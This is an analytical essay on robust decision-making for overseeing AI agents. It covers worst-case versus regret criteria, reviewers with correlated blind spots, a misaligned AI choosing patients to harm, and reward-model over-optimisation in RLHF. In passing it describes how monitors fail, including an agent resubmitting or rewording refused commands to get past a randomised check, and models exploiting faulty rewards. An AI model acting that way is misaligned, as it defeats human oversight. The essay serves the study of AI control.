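One way to combine the two is to ask how likely the worst overseer would have to be for the caution to pay. If the overseer is either the expected one or the worst one, and both policies have the same worst overseer, the robust policy has the higher expected result when the probability of the worst one exceeds

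usefulness cost ÷ (usefulness cost + protection gained)

This is 0.79/1.80, or 44 percent, for the set that starts at 0, and 99 percent for the set that starts at 0.5. A designer who uses a worst-case method because they can't name a probability may still be able to judge whether 44 percent is far too high.

The answer also depends on the size of the harm, which is often harder to estimate than the catch rate. If a share p of actions are bad and each does harm h, the break-even catch rate is 1 − (1 − p)/(p × h). When 1 percent of actions are bad and h is 99, the break-even rate is zero, so the actions are worth allowing without any reviewer. When h is 1,000, the break-even rate is 0.901, slightly above the expected reviewer's catch rate. Refusing is then nominally best too, so its usefulness cost is zero. The usefulness cost is also zero at the original stakes if the designer expects reviewers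 like the fresh testers in Anthropic's study, who stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Allowing the actions would then be worth −0.67, so refusing is better even without a worst-case assumption.

So far the designer has had only two policies to choose from. Suppose the agent could also work on a copy of the project, where a good action is worth only 0.5 because someone has to transfer the results, but a bad action does harm of only 40. This third policy is worth 0.455 with the expected reviewer and 0.095 with one who catches nothing. It becomes the robust policy for the widest ambiguity set, lowering the usefulness cost from 0.79 to 0.335 and raising the protection gained to 1.105. A high usefulness cost may therefore mean that the designer has too few policies to choose from, rather than that the ambiguity set is too large.

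The calculation makes two simplifications that favour refusing. It gives refusal a value of 0, which assumes that a refused user gives up, but they might run the command by a less safe route. It also maximises worst-case value, whereas a designer who minimised worst-case regret would keep allowing actions over a wider range of reviewers.

### A budget for how much goes wrong at once

A designer with many reviewers can allow for any of them being bad without assuming that all of them are. Bertsimas and Sim showed a way to do this in *The Price of Robustness* (2003). Each uncertain quantity has an expected value and a range around it. The designer sets a **budget of uncertainty**, written Γ, which limits how many quantities can be at their worst together, and the plan must work whichever quantities those are. A budget of zero ignores the uncertainty, and a budget equal to the number of quantities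 gives Soyster's older approach, which guards against all of them being at their worst at once.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 8*, from a course on optimisation, works through their example of packing a bag. There are 200 items, each with a known value and an expected weight between 20 and 29, and the bag holds 4,000. Any item may turn out up to 10 percent lighter or heavier than expected. The packer wants the most valuable selection for which

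total expected weight + the Γ largest possible increases among the packed items ≤ 4,000

The results for five budgets were:

| Budget Γ | Value packed | Value lost | Limit on the chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | none | 50 percent |
| 2.8 | 5,585 | 0.13 percent | 45 percent |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 82 | 5,408 | 3.29 percent | 5 in a billion |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5 percent | 0 |

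A budget of 36.8 means that 36 weights can be at their worst and one more can go 80 percent of the way to its worst. With no protection, the packer fills the bag to its expected limit, and it is too heavy about half the time. Giving up 86 of value reduces that chance to about 0.6 percent. Full protection means giving up another 223, and the last 125 of that reduces the chance from five in a billion to zero.

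Partial protection works so well because light items offset heavy ones. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of items. For a chance of failure below 1 percent, the lecture gives a budget of about 34 for 200 quantities and about 24 for 100. For ten quantities the budget is more than eight, and for five it covers all of them, so a team of five reviewers gains nothing from the method at that standard.

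In the reviewer example, suppose 200 reviewers each handle an equal share of the actions. The designer expects each to catch 60 percent of the bad ones, but any of them might catch anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. If all 200 are at their worst, allowing the actions is worth −0.61, so a designer who wants full protection refuses them and gives up the 0.19 that allowing them would be worth if the reviewers performed as expected. With a budget of 34, the lowest average catch rate is about 53 percent. That is above break-even, so allowing is the robust policy and the usefulness cost is zero. If the reviewers' deviations are independent and symmetric, the chance that the average falls below that 53 percent is at most about 1 percent.

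### Reviewers who miss the same things

The 1 percent figure doesn't hold if the reviewers' errors are linked. Suppose they all learned the job from the same handbook, which is equally likely to be excellent or useless, so they all catch either 100 percent of the bad actions or 20 percent. Each reviewer still has the range and average that the designer assumed, but there is now a 50 percent chance that the group's average catch rate is only 20 percent, so the chance of failure is 50 percent instead of at most 1 percent. A designer who can't rule out such a handbook has to calculate the guarantee as if there were one reviewer instead of 200.

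Software engineers have tested a similar assumption. To make a program more reliable, they can have several teams write it separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. According to an abstract on the website of KTH, a Swedish technical university, Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 separately prepared versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

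Language models used as reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

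Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey sampling. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent reviewers. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so nine of them were worth 2.2, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. Using different developers hardly helped, since the three most closely correlated pairs each came from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

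Much smaller correlations would make the budget for 200 reviewers inadequate. At a correlation of 0.05, the 200 are equivalent to about 18 independent reviewers. As a rough guide, the rule that required protection against 17 percent of the reviewers being at their worst would then require protection against about 60 percent. In the example, this would reduce the lowest average catch rate to about 36 percent, well below break-even, so the robust policy would be to refuse.

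People may be more independent of each other than models are. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of such questions. But Kohli treated the people as interchangeable and the majority's answer as correct, so the estimate doesn't count mistakes that most people make, which are the most dangerous kind for an overseer of an AI agent to make.

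Comparing reviewers with each other won't reveal such mistakes either, because they all give the same answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) partly addresses this by looking for contradictions that the reviewers share. If every reviewer approves a command, and every reviewer also says that a file it would delete must be kept, they have all made at least one error, even if nobody knows which answer was wrong. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the shared error but no maximum, because reviewers can also share a mistake without contradicting themselves. To measure those mistakes, a designer would need to plant actions already known to be bad.

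### When the doubt is about the AI

The same trade-off arises when the people are reliable but the AI may not be. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI decide which patients receive a treatment. The treatment is worth 1 to a patient it helps and −1 to a patient it harms, and no treatment is worth 0. The designer knows how often the treatment succeeds in each group of patients but not which individuals will benefit. The AI may be aligned and make the designer's result as good as possible, or misaligned and make it as bad as possible.

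Fudenberg and Liang's June 2026 version compares the best case with the worst case, whereas the four-number table compares the expected case with the worst. In their best case, the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as possible, so a cautious designer appears to give up more than they would if the comparison used a realistic expectation. They define the risk-reward frontier as the set of result pairs in which neither result can be improved without worsening the other.

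The designer has two safeguards. One is to fix the share of each group that gets treated, leaving the AI to choose the individuals. The other is to limit how much the AI's information can reveal about who will benefit. For a group in which the treatment works for 4 patients in 9, three of the possible choices are:

| Limits on the AI | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
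| Treat 4/9 of the group, with unlimited information | 4/9 | −4/9 |
| Treat 1/6 of the group, with limited information | 1/6 | −1/18 |

With unlimited information, an aligned AI treats exactly the patients who will benefit, but a misaligned one can treat only patients who won't. Fudenberg and Liang proved that when information is unlimited, every gain in the best case requires an equal loss in the worst case, whatever the group's success rate. For example, in a group where the treatment works for 70 percent, treating everyone without the AI is worth 0.4. Relying on the AI raises the best case to 0.7 and lowers the worst to 0.1.

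Changing the share treated therefore changes the size of the possible gain and loss, but not the ratio between them. If the designer scores a policy by a weighted average of the two cases, the best choice is to rely on the AI fully when the worst case's weight is below one half, and not at all when it is above one half.

Limiting the AI's information improves the tradeoff between the best and worst cases. In the last row of the table, the designer gives the AI only data that shows every patient as having at least a one-third chance of success. A misaligned AI can no longer pick out the patients who are certain to be harmed, so at least a third of those it treats will benefit. An aligned AI can still find some patients who are certain to benefit, but at most one sixth of the group, because the overall success rate is 4/9 and everyone else has at least a one-third chance (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 =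 4/9). The best case is now three times as far above zero as the worst case is below it. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this choice scores 1/36, while treating 4/9 of the group with unlimited information scores −1/9.

Raising the minimum chance from one third to 0.4 improves the ratio from three to five, but the best case falls from 0.167 to 0.074. The designer is again trading usefulness for safety, but at a better rate than before.

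Where treatment usually fails, Fudenberg and Liang would limit what the AI can learn about who will clearly be harmed, but let it learn as much as it can about who will clearly benefit. Where treatment usually works, they would do the reverse.

When gains and harms are equal, the AI is most worth using for groups whose chance of success is closest to even, because the designer loses least there by letting it choose. A cautious designer should therefore stop using it first for the groups furthest from even. The minimum chance of success can't be higher than a group's average, so it gives little protection to a group where treatment works for one patient in ten. The formulas imply that a designer should stop relying on the AI for that group once the worst case has a weight of about 0.56. The threshold is about 0.71 for the group with a 70 percent success rate and 0.9 for the group with a rate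 of 4/9.

In the reviewer example, too, allowing only half of the agent's actions would halve both the expected gain of 0.79 and the worst-case loss of 1.01, so their ratio would stay the same. Moving the agent to a copy of the project changed the ratio because it reduced the harm of a bad action more than it reduced the value of a good one.

Information limits may be harder to apply to a real AI than to the one in the model, because the designer has to know the most that a set of data could reveal, even to a system that finds patterns the designer can't see. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to work out these limits from real data. They also leave out AI systems that are only partly misaligned, and assume that the AI and the data are either both favorable to the designer or both unfavorable. A misaligned AI working with ordinary data might do less damage than their worst case. The designer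 would then be giving up usefulness to guard against a misaligned AI and unfavorable data happening to occur together.

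## Choosing between worst-case value and worst-case regret

An ambiguity set does not settle the policy by itself, because the designer still has to decide what counts as doing badly. The robust policy of the earlier sections counts any low result against a policy, even if no other policy could have done better. The alternative is to count only the regret, which for policy π under model m is

R(π, m) = (the highest V(π′, m) that any policy π′ achieves) − V(π, m)

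The **minimax-regret** policy has the smallest maximum regret over the set U. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes regret as a measure of how much ignorance of the true model lowers the quality of a decision.

Maximising worst-case value and minimising worst-case regret select the same policy when the best achievable value is the same under every model, because regret is then a constant minus the value. They can select different policies when some models are bad for every policy. A designer who maximises worst-case value then picks the policy that does best under those models, even if it gives up a lot of value under the others.

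Training agents in simulated mazes shows the difference. In one environment, the agent has to reach a piece of cheese that is nearly always in the corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead. An adversary choosing training mazes to minimise value would favour unsolvable ones, from which the agent learns nothing. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary maximising regret favours mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and the agent still goes to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that regret-based methods taught the agent to look for the cheese even when such mazes made up as little as 1 percent of the supply, while training on the ordinary mix did not.

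### A reviewer who might catch anything

In the last section's example, refusing an agent's actions was worth 0, and allowing them under review was worth 0.99 − 2(1 − c) per action, where c is the reviewer's catch rate. If c can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the designer who maximises worst-case value still refuses everything, because the reviewer might catch nothing.

That designer has no regret if the reviewer is useless, but misses 0.99 per action if the reviewer is perfect. A designer who allows everything has the opposite problem, with a regret of 1.01 if the reviewer is useless and none if the reviewer is perfect. A mixture does better than either. If the designer allows a share q of the actions, chosen at random, the regret is (1 − q) × 0.99 with the perfect reviewer and q × 1.01 with the useless one. (Reviewers in between never produce a larger regret than both extremes.) The two are equal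 when q is 0.99/2.00, or 49.5 percent:

| Policy | Reviewer catches 90 percent | Reviewer catches nothing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0.79 | −1.01 | 1.01 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Allow 49.5 percent at random | 0.39 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The usefulness cost falls from 0.79 to 0.40, but the designer accepts a possible loss of 0.50 per action, which refusing would have avoided. Better information about the catch rate, even its exact value, could improve the result by at most the largest regret, 0.50 per action.

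Minimax regret also avoids the jump that made the robust policy look unreasonable in the last section, where that policy gave up 0.79 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. If the catch rate lies between a and 1, and a is below the break-even point of 0.505, the minimax-regret share is 0.99/(2 − 2a). The share falls from 99 percent when a is 0.5 to 66 percent when a is 0.25 and 49.5 percent when a is 0.

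However, minimax regret is sensitive to how good the best reviewer in the set is, which makes no difference to worst-case value here, so a designer using it has to justify that assumption as carefully as the one about the worst reviewer. Refusing has high regret mainly because the reviewer might be perfect. If the designer decides that no real reviewer catches more than 60 percent, the most that refusing can forgo drops to 0.19, and the minimax-regret share drops from 49.5 to about 16 percent. If every reviewer in the set is below break-even, as the testers in Anthropic's study would be, both rules refuse everything.

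The choice that minimises worst-case regret can also depend on options the designer doesn't choose. Suppose the designer can't randomise. Refusing is then slightly better than allowing everything, with a largest regret of 0.99 against 1.01. Now add a reckless mode worth 1.10 per action with a perfect reviewer and −3 with a useless one. The largest regret from refusing rises to 1.10, while that from allowing everything stays at 1.01 and that from the reckless mode is 3, so the designer switches from refusing to allowing everything.

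Some decision theorists reject minimax regret for this reason, but Manski concluded in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that such reversals are not a sound reason to dismiss it. The practical danger for an AI developer is that whoever lists the options can skew the result, so the list should contain only options the company would really use.

Some evidence suggests that minimising the largest regret works better in ordinary conditions than minimising the largest cost. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) simulated random problems with two scenarios and found that minimising the largest regret gave a lower average cost. The average weighted both scenarios equally, so it measures typical performance rather than protection against the worst case.

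### Leaving it to chance

Few users would accept an agent that randomly refuses half of their requests. Randomizing is less strange in Manski's setting, where a planner can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Splitting the population avoids giving everyone the worse treatment, and the planner's formula gives the same 49.5 percent. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that minimax regret always calls for such a mixture when there are two options and real doubt about which is better.

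A long series of small actions resembles a population, but a single decision, such as whether to give an agent permanent access to a company's servers, does not. The designer would have to toss a coin, and the regret of 0.50 is an average taken before the coin lands. Afterwards, the company has either granted or refused access, and the possible regret is again 1.01 or 0.99.

Randomising also works only if nothing harmful can adapt to the outcome. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, showed that for a broad class of cautious objectives, a random decision beats every fixed one in some problems. Their random device is independent of everything uncertain in the problem. An agent that can resubmit a refused command breaks that condition. If each attempt has a 49.5 percent chance of reaching the reviewer, at least one of three attempts will get there 87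 percent of the time. The designer would need to draw once per command and apply the result to every resubmission, even if the agent rewords the command.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Suppose each allowed action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreparable disaster. Over 10,000 actions, allowing everything leads to disaster with a probability of 63 percent. A lottery that allows 49.5 percent of actions lowers that to 39 percent, but it only delays the disaster, since the probability is back to 63 percent after 20,000 actions.

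Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make a related criticism of regret guarantees in machine learning. Most of these guarantees drive the average regret per step towards zero, which allows any number of serious mistakes. For irreparable harm, Plaut and colleagues require the total chance of catastrophe to approach that of a mentor the system can ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

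Splitting gives even less protection when harm spreads. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) reserves precaution for harm that spreads and can't be undone, rather than local harm. A planner who gives a bad drug to half the patients harms at most that half, but an agent that releases a self-copying program onto a shared network can also harm users whose requests it refused.

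A designer who knows which actions are reversible can do better than a lottery. Suppose half of the actions are reversible, and a bad reversible action does harm of 40 while a bad irreversible one does harm of 360, so the average is still 200. Allowing every reversible action and refusing all the others is worth 0.475 per action with the expected reviewer and 0.295 with one who catches nothing, compared with 0.39 and −0.50 for the lottery. The largest regret is 0.495, slightly below the lottery's original figure, and a careless reviewer cannot let a harmful irreversible action through.

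Sorting doesn't help with harm that nobody foresaw. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) multiplies the regret from unforeseen events by a weight between 0 and 1, which expresses how far those events belong in the set. The rule chooses the safe option, refusing, if the risky option's weighted regret exceeds the most that refusing could forgo in the foreseen cases. If refusing could forgo 0.99, the weight has to exceed 0.98 when a surprise could cause a regret of 1.01, but 0.02 is enough when it could cause a regret of 50. This allows precaution without always requiring it, but the designer has to put some upper limit on the regret from a surprise, because otherwise any positive weight leads to refusal.

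### A stand-in for human judgement

The choice between value and regret also arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the overseers are people who pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so that a bigger gap between two scores means a higher chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes many answers, which the reward model scores because people could not rate them quickly enough, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

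The method can be very effective. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2022 result in which people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one with 175 billion that was not. But the reward model is wrong about some answers, and training makes the language model more likely to produce them, which is the same problem as with the reviewer who has a rare blind spot.

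**Reward over-optimization** is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising but the real quality of the answers stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the human. They trained a "proxy" reward model on the gold model's judgements, optimized a language model against the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model and its starting point, and then fell. (This divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers.) The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across different training methods and model sizes, sometimes before training has completed one pass through its data.

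Developers commonly respond by limiting the distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of human feedback can take a model. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed distance, the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Beyond a distance of about log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks over-optimizing. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that feedback has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. Developers therefore can't expect to remove the reward model's errors by collecting more comparisons, so they have to decide how to act on scores they know are partly wrong.

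### Two ways to distrust a score

Limiting how far the language model can move leaves the faulty scores unchanged. Wang and colleagues instead treat the scores as uncertain. Their nominal model is the reward model's list of scores for every possible answer to a prompt. The ambiguity set contains all probability distributions over such lists within a Wasserstein distance δ of the nominal one. This distance is the smallest average change in scores, summed over all answers, needed to turn one distribution into the other.

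Only the average score of each answer affects the expected result, so the set reduces to a single limit on how far the true scores may differ from the reward model's, which is δ in total. An opponent can divide that error among the answers in any way, or put it all on one. The set does not distinguish between error from careless raters, biased raters, or a reward model that generalises badly.

Let rᵢ be the reward model's score for answer i and πᵢ the probability that the language model gives that answer. Both objectives then have short formulas:

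- Worst-case value: maximise Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ × (the largest πᵢ)
- Worst-case regret: minimise δ + (the largest value of rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ

Under worst-case value, the opponent does the most damage by subtracting δ from the score of the most likely answer, so the language model limits the damage by spreading its probability evenly. Under worst-case regret, the opponent adds δ to the score of an answer that already has a high score but a low probability, so that the language model misses an excellent answer. The language model limits this damage by giving more probability to high-scoring answers, since missing those would cause the most regret.

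Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 0, the budget δ is 2, and p is the probability of the first answer. When p is at least 0.5, the worst-case value is p − 2p = −p, and the best choice is p = 0.5. The worst-case regret is 3 − 3p for p up to 0.75 and p above that, so the best choice is p = 0.75.

| Split between the answers | Result if the scores are right | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
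|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 (trust the scores) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75/25 (minimax regret) | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50/50 (best worst-case value) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The usefulness cost is 0.25 for the regret policy and 0.5 for the value policy. If the first answer is really worth 3, the even split has a regret of 1.5, because the language model gives a worthless answer half the time instead of always giving the one worth 3.

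With these two answers, the value policy jumps, as it did in the reviewer example. Both policies follow the scores completely while δ is below 1. At a δ of 1.1, the value policy splits evenly between the answers, while the regret policy gives the second answer less than 5 percent of the time. As δ grows further, the regret policy moves gradually towards an even split.

For longer lists, Wang and colleagues proved that the regret policy follows a "water-filling" rule. The rule uses a threshold t, which falls as δ rises. Every answer except the best gets a probability of (rᵢ − t)/δ if its score rᵢ is above the threshold and zero otherwise. The best answer gets the remaining probability. With scores of 10, 9 and 4 and a δ of 4, the threshold is 7.5, so the second answer gets 1.5/4, or 37.5 percent, the first gets 62.5 percent and the third gets zero. At a δ of 20, the threshold drops to 1 and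 the probabilities are 45, 40 and 15 percent.

The value policy uses the scores to decide which top answers to include, then divides the probability equally among them, regardless of their order. The three answers get 50, 50 and 0 percent at a δ of 4, and a third each at a δ of 20.

### If the ranking is right

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy does at least as well as the value policy whenever the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even if its scores are wrong. For any j, the regret policy gives the model's top j answers at least as much total probability as the value policy does. If the ranking is correct, these are the best j answers, so the regret policy's true expected result can't be lower than the value policy's.

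The theorem is more about the usefulness lost to caution than about protection. If the ranking is correct, the best policy is to give the top answer every time. Caution is then unnecessary, and the theorem shows that the regret policy loses less usefulness than the value policy. But over-optimization happens because the ranking is wrong for some answers, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those. In the example with two answers, if the second is really worth 1 and the first 0, the regret policy gets 0.25 and the value policy gets 0.5.

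How often this happens depends on which answers the language model produces. The main reward model in the experiments agreed with the judge on 85.7 percent of answer pairs. If the ranking were right that often in the example, and the true gap were always 1, the regret policy would average about 0.68 and the value policy 0.5. But the agreement rate comes from a fixed sample of pairs, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, so the ranking may be less reliable among the answers the trained model gives.

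Wang and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't need a correct ranking. If two policies rely on the same doubtful answer, the doubt lowers the worst-case value of both, but it cancels out of the regret, which depends only on the difference between them. Their guarantee for the regret policy can therefore be tighter, although it can also be looser if one of the plausible rivals relies heavily on poorly tested answers.

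### The experiment

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training method works with samples. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and the reward model scores them. The regret method adds a bonus for answers with a high score and a low probability. The "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one of the 16, while the "soft" version spreads it over several so that a single odd sample matters less. With a "dynamic" budget, δ grows as the language model moves away from its starting point and the reward model becomes less likely to be reliable.

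Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and ran each method with five random seeds. A separate, larger reward model acted as the judge on 512 prompts kept out of training. Training never optimized the language model against this judge's scores. The comparison included PPO and GRPO, two standard training methods that take the reward model's scores at face value. The gains below are improvements over the starting model, at the point in training where the judge's score peaked:

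| Method | Peak gain according to the judge | Gain according to the training reward model at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft with dynamic budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Four other remedies for over-optimization, including averaging several reward models, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00.

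The hard version is the closer match to the worst-case-value method, and its lead of 0.38 is the best evidence here for preferring regret to value. But it did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO, which have no protection against a wrong reward model. The regret method beat them only after Wang and colleagues added the soft bonus and the dynamic budget. They chose its settings from a grid, guided by the judge's scores, while the worst-case-value run used a fixed budget. Some of the gap between 1.43 and 0.79 may therefore come from these additions and the tuning.

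The worst-case-value run moved about as far from the starting model as the soft regret run did, and the training reward model scored the two almost equally, so the worst-case-value run doesn't look overcautious in the way the theory suggests. The judge, however, rated its answers lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to excessive pessimism, but these figures don't show how the pessimism caused it.

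The advantage also depends on how wrong the reward model is. The methods performed similarly when the reward model agreed with the judge on 95.2 percent of pairs, but when it agreed on only 73.6 percent, over-optimization was more severe and caution could help more. A developer would want to know this agreement rate before choosing a method.

Five runs per method is a small sample for judging a lead of 0.16 over GRPO, and a model with half a billion parameters is tiny by current standards. It isn't obvious whether a larger model would strengthen or weaken the result. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects earlier findings, which are mixed. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes of language model and saw little effect, and another study found less over-optimization in a model with 6.9 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. But more capable agents have often been better at exploiting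 a faulty reward.

A reward model, not a person, judged the final answers. The same model had labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to train the main training reward model, so the experiment measures how well each method works when one model imperfectly imitates another. The judge's own mistakes about human preferences don't count against any method, and a method that exploited them would look better than it is. Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model as their judge, with 70 billion parameters, and left tests with human preferences to future work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking any system trained with a reward model against fresh human judgements, and a developer choosing between value and regret would need that comparison too.

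## Choosing the shape and size of the ambiguity set

Worst-case value and worst-case regret both depend on which overseers the ambiguity set contains, but the examples so far have assumed a range. Lowering the worst possible catch rate from 60 to 50 percent made the robust policy refuse every action, so the designer needs a reason to choose one number over the other. When several things about the overseer are uncertain, the designer also has to choose the set's shape, which determines which kinds of error count as small.

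### What each shape guards against

In the reviewer example, an action has three possible results. If the catch rate is 0.9, then 99 percent of actions are good and go ahead, 0.9 percent are bad but the reviewer stops them, and 0.1 percent are bad and get through. An ambiguity set usually contains all alternative probabilities for these results that are within some distance ε of the nominal model. The nominal probability of result i is pᵢ, and the alternative is qᵢ.

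A smooth divergence adds up pᵢ × φ(qᵢ/pᵢ), where φ is a smooth curve that is zero when the ratio is 1 and rises on either side. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the last section is one example. A drastic change to one probability adds much more to the total than slight changes to many. This suits a reviewer who is slightly worse at everything than the designer thinks, perhaps because of haste. But the set contains only reweightings of results that the nominal model already allows, so if the reviewer caught every bad action in the designer's records, every reviewer in the set will catch every bad action too.

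Total variation adds up the differences |qᵢ − pᵢ|. In a set of size ε, an opponent can move ε/2 of the probability from the best result to the worst. This measure suits cases where a small number of approvals are as bad as possible, such as those given by a thief with a stolen password.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call a set "budgeted" if no result can become more than 1 + ε times as likely as under the nominal model. (This is not the budget Γ of the bag-packing example.) A budgeted set suits an AI that favours, within limits, the actions its reviewer tends to miss. The worst-case expected result over this set equals the average over the worst 1/(1 + ε) of cases, so a designer who lets any result become up to five times as likely is planning for the worst fifth of cases.

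Under the Wasserstein distance from the last section, changing a case into a similar one adds less distance than changing it into a very different one. A Wasserstein set can include unrecorded cases, which suits a reviewer who sees commands slightly different from the recorded ones. However, the designer has to put a number on how different two commands are, which is hard because one mistyped character can turn a routine clean-up into a disaster. These sets can also be too cautious when extreme events are rare, so *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) combines the Wasserstein distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

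### How fragile a policy is

Gotoh and colleagues remark that people in this field optimise robustness without ever measuring it. Their own measure, **worst-case sensitivity**, is the rate at which a policy's expected result worsens as the set begins to grow from nothing. For a small set,

worst-case value ≈ expected value under the nominal model − g(ε) × worst-case sensitivity

where g(ε) is √ε for smooth divergences and ε for the other three shapes. The sensitivity has a simple formula for each shape:

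| Shape | Worst-case sensitivity | Overseer failure it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth divergence | a multiple of the standard deviation of the results | slightly worse at everything |
| Total variation | half the range from best to worst result | a few disastrous approvals |
| Budgeted | best result minus expected result | an AI that favours the reviewer's weak points, within limits |
| Wasserstein | steepest loss per unit of distance from a recorded case | commands slightly unlike the recorded ones |

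All of these formulas except the Wasserstein one measure how spread out the results are. If every result were equally good, errors in the probabilities wouldn't matter.

The formulas give these results for the reviewer who catches 90 percent. "Work on a copy" is the policy from the earlier calculation, where a good action is worth 0.5 and a bad one does harm of 40.

| Policy | Expected value | Standard deviation | Half the range | Best minus expected |
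|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow under review | 0.79 | 6.35 | 100.5 | 0.21 |
| Work on a copy | 0.455 | 1.28 | 20.25 | 0.045 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a total-variation set, the worst-case value of allowing is 0.79 − 100.5ε and that of working on a copy is 0.455 − 20.25ε. The designer should switch to the copy if about 2 in 1,000 actions might be harmful ones that get through instead of good ones, and refuse everything if about 11 in 1,000 might. With a budgeted set, the designer should switch to the copy if harmful approvals might be about three times as common as expected. The sizes of the two sets are in different units, so a designer who changes the shape has to choose the size again.

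The approximation is also useful for larger sets. In *Worst-Case Sensitivity* (2020), Gotoh, Kim and Lim showed that the formula never understates the worst-case loss if g(ε) = ε and the loss grows more slowly as the set gets larger, which holds for all the sets they consider.

The wrong shape can leave a policy more fragile than it would be with no protection. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a shop deciding how much stock to order. It buys items at 2, sells them at 10, loses another 4 for each sale it misses, and gets nothing for unsold items. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high. The nominally best order is 24 items. A smooth-divergence set raises the order to 44, which protects the shop against its worst days. A budgeted set lowers it to 18, because its penalty depends only on how far the expected result is below the best one. The shop can reduce that gap by making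 its best days less profitable, but this makes its worst days worse.

Economists have seen something similar with rules for setting interest rates. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports that uncertainty about the economy weakened the recommended response in one tradition and strengthened it in another, depending on how researchers modeled the uncertainty.

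Gotoh and colleagues recommend looking at the results of the nominally best policy before choosing a shape. If the rare bad results are far worse than the rest, as they are for an agent that can delete shared files, the designer needs a set that penalises them. The budgeted penalty gives them no extra weight, because it counts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 200 the same as a 1 in 10 chance of losing 2. The Wasserstein set fails in the shop example because its penalty is the same for every sensible order. It has no effect until the set is large, and then it leads to an order outside the range of recorded demand.

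### Why a little caution can be cheap

Suppose a designer chooses how many hours x an agent works between reviews. The expected value is 25 − (x − 5)² and the variance is 4x². Five hours gives the highest expected value, 25, with a variance of 100. Cutting the time to four and a half hours lowers the expected value by 1 percent and the variance by 19 percent. Cutting it to two and a half hours lowers the expected value by 25 percent and the variance by 75 percent. The first half-hour cut barely lowers the expected value because small changes in x have little effect near the peak, while the variance falls steadily as x decreases.

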